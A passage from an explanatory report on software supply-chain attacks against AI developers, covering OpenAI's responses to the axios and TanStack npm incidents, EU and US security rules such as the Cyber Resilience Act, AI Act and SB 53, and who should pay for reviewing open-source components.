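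OpenAI then began setting a minimum age for packages across the company and adding software to check where they came from. It had not finished when the TanStack worm appeared on 11 May, 41 days after the axios attack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the worm reached two employees' computers that did not yet have the new settings and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace certificates again and asked Mac users to update a second time by 12 June.

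OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the second infection. It is worrying that a company with its resources had not applied these simple settings everywhere after almost six weeks, although a company with ten computers might do it in an afternoon.

Both attacks used packages that a huge number of organisations install, so OpenAI was unlikely to be the only AI developer they reached. OpenAI had to tell users what had happened because they needed to update their apps. A developer that could repair the damage without involving users would have less reason to disclose an attack.

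### What developers disclose

AI developers reveal more about protecting their models from theft than about checking the code they install. OpenAI's two statements describe fixed versions, waiting periods and provenance checks. They don't say how long the waiting periods are or who reviews a new dependency before staff use it.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights and that staff computers ran only approved programs. In the same month, it amended its safety policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard was meant to stop. Anthropic was candid about this exclusion, which shows that companies can mean very different things when they say they protect against insiders.

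Developers disclose even less about training data. The system cards (safety reports) that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their main 2025 models list broad sources, such as public web pages and paid contractors, and describe filtering in general terms. They don't report how many poisoned documents the filters would catch, so outsiders can't tell whether 250 would get through.

A clearer picture of what developers have promised comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks developers to:

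- carry out background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights
- limit how many people have direct access to those weights
- check training data for signs of tampering
- test the integrity of their staff periodically
- review software interfaces that can reach the weights.

The code's list of security measures doesn't include checking third-party packages. It does include regular software updates, which help protect against known flaws, but a developer who updated without a waiting period could have installed the malicious axios release.

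Much of the list is about theft. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework based on the code (METR, 2025). The template exempts a model from its security measures if the weights of a more capable model are already public. This makes sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free. It makes less sense for sabotage, because a company that deploys an agent on a modest model can still suffer badly if someone has poisoned it.

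### The rules in December 2026

Two EU laws apply to this problem. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, and the AI Act covers AI models and systems. California has SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | manufacturers (companies that put software or devices on the EU market) | report exploited flaws and severe incidents, starting within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
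| Cyber Resilience Act, main rules | the same manufacturers | check components, list them and repair flaws | 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, stewards | organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use | have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some problems | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, most capable models | their developers | adequate cybersecurity | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
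| AI Act, high-risk systems | mainly their makers | security, including against data poisoning | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 53 | large frontier developers | publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | January 2026 |
| NIST profile | nobody | advice on secure development | published July 2024 |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring companies to check what they use. It requires manufacturers to exercise "due diligence" over outside components, including free ones. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

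Volunteers have no such duties. The European Commission says that the Act doesn't cover people who contribute to projects that others are responsible for, and that it generally excludes software its makers don't monetise. The Act would not have applied to Tan or Collin, although laws against computer crime would still apply to Tan. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act and unprepared for it. This figure overstates the problem, because many of them have no duties under the Act.

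If the axios attack had happened after 11 September, OpenAI would probably have had to warn European authorities within 24 hours of discovering it. The Act treats an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in a product. OpenAI published its statement ten days after the malicious version ran and didn't say when it had noticed the attack. Faster reports would help other victims, but only after someone has found the backdoor.

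The required list of components has to cover only direct dependencies. The travel agent has three of these among its ten packages, and certifi isn't one of the three. Fermigier (2026) adds in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the Act doesn't cover web services. An agent that customers reach only through the travel company's website would therefore fall outside it, while one built into a phone app would probably be covered.

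Official sources are unclear about when stewards must start reporting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes their duty alongside the September deadline. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives December 2027. The December date fits the law better, because the article that imposes the duty on stewards doesn't apply until then. Stewards face no fines in any case.

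This lighter treatment could matter for agent frameworks, because many companies give away one edition of their software and sell another. Fermigier points out that the English text of the Act appears to bar a manufacturer from also being a steward, while the French text bars it only for the same product. The Commission's July 2026 guidance goes further than either and lets a company be the steward of its free edition and the manufacturer of its paid one. The guidance isn't binding, but if courts accept it, a framework's maker may face no fine under the Act for a malicious release of the free edition, even if thousands of agents are running it.

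The AI Act's security rules for general-purpose models reach far fewer companies. The chairs who drafted the code's safety and security chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to them. Developers can also comply without following the code. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

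The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, explicitly mention data poisoning. They also require component suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs, but exempt those who publish free open-source tools. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A travel-booking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

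SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law lets them choose the measures and has no specific rule about open-source packages.

NIST's advice best covers the missing checks on components. Its profile for AI recommends examining training data for poisoning, and the general guidance behind that profile recommends verifying open-source components. But NIST's advice is voluntary, as is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

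### Paying maintainers

The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for free components but does not require them to pay the components' developers. Fermigier lists who pays maintainers among the questions still unsettled.

Some money does reach open-source projects. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Afterwards, technology companies pledged more than $3 million over three years to OpenSSL and other neglected projects. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had invested more than €20 million of public money in about 60 projects by early 2025. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which began in 2024 with $1.25 million from GitHub and its partners, gives each chosen project security training and $10,000, enough to pay a programmer with a $150,000 salary for about three and a half weeks.

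There is little evidence that paying maintainers reduces risk. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of businesses, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. But Tidelift had an interest in that result, and companies may prefer to fund projects that are already well run. No public study seems to have tested whether funded projects have fewer planted flaws, and such flaws are so rare that a study would need a very large sample.

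Paying maintainers would probably help against some insiders. Tarr might have kept event-stream if he had been paid to maintain it, and Collin might have felt less pressure to share control of xz. But pay would do little to stop attackers from hijacking an honest maintainer's account, as they did at axios. It could even reward an attacker. A grant to xz in 2023 might have gone partly to Tan, who was then doing most of the maintenance. Funders worried about insiders would get more protection by paying an independent person to review releases, which would also let small projects require a second approval.

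### Whether those who profit should do the checking

It seems fair that whoever profits from a component should check it. The volunteer who wrote certifi gets nothing from the travel company's sales, and the company could not sell much without certifi or something like it.

The benefit of reviewing an open-source package is spread over so many users that each has little reason to pay for it. Suppose a thousand companies use a package, and reviewing every release costs $50,000 a year but would save each company an average of $500 a year. The total saving is $500,000, ten times the cost, but no single company would spend $50,000 to save $500. The companies could share one review for $50 each, whereas separate reviews would cost them $50 million in total and repeat the same work a thousand times.

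Certifying all 11,508 packages in the reference stack would take about 300 experts, who would cost about $60 million a year at a hypothetical $200,000 each. That is far more than any maintainer or small deployer could pay, but frontier developers, cloud companies and framework makers could afford it together.

Profit is also a poor guide to who is at risk. A public hospital makes no profit from an agent that handles patients' records, but it should still check the agent's components. The group that can check a component most cheaply may earn almost nothing from it, as with PyPI.

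It would be better for those who profit to pay for review, and for the work to go to whoever can review a package once for everyone. Deployers would still have to set their own permissions and decide how long to wait before installing a package. Shared review could not have protected OpenAI from a workflow that installed axios before anyone had time to examine it.

If payments were voluntary, each of the thousand companies would be tempted to let the others pay. Fines give them a reason to contribute, and the Cyber Resilience Act will make fines possible in Europe from December 2027. How well this works will depend on what regulators accept as due diligence. In September 2026, Fermigier found that the EU had published no harmonised standards under the Act and had no scheme for certifying the security of open-source components. If regulators accept an automatic scan, companies will buy scanners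 and have no new reason to pay for the kind of review that might have caught the xz backdoor.
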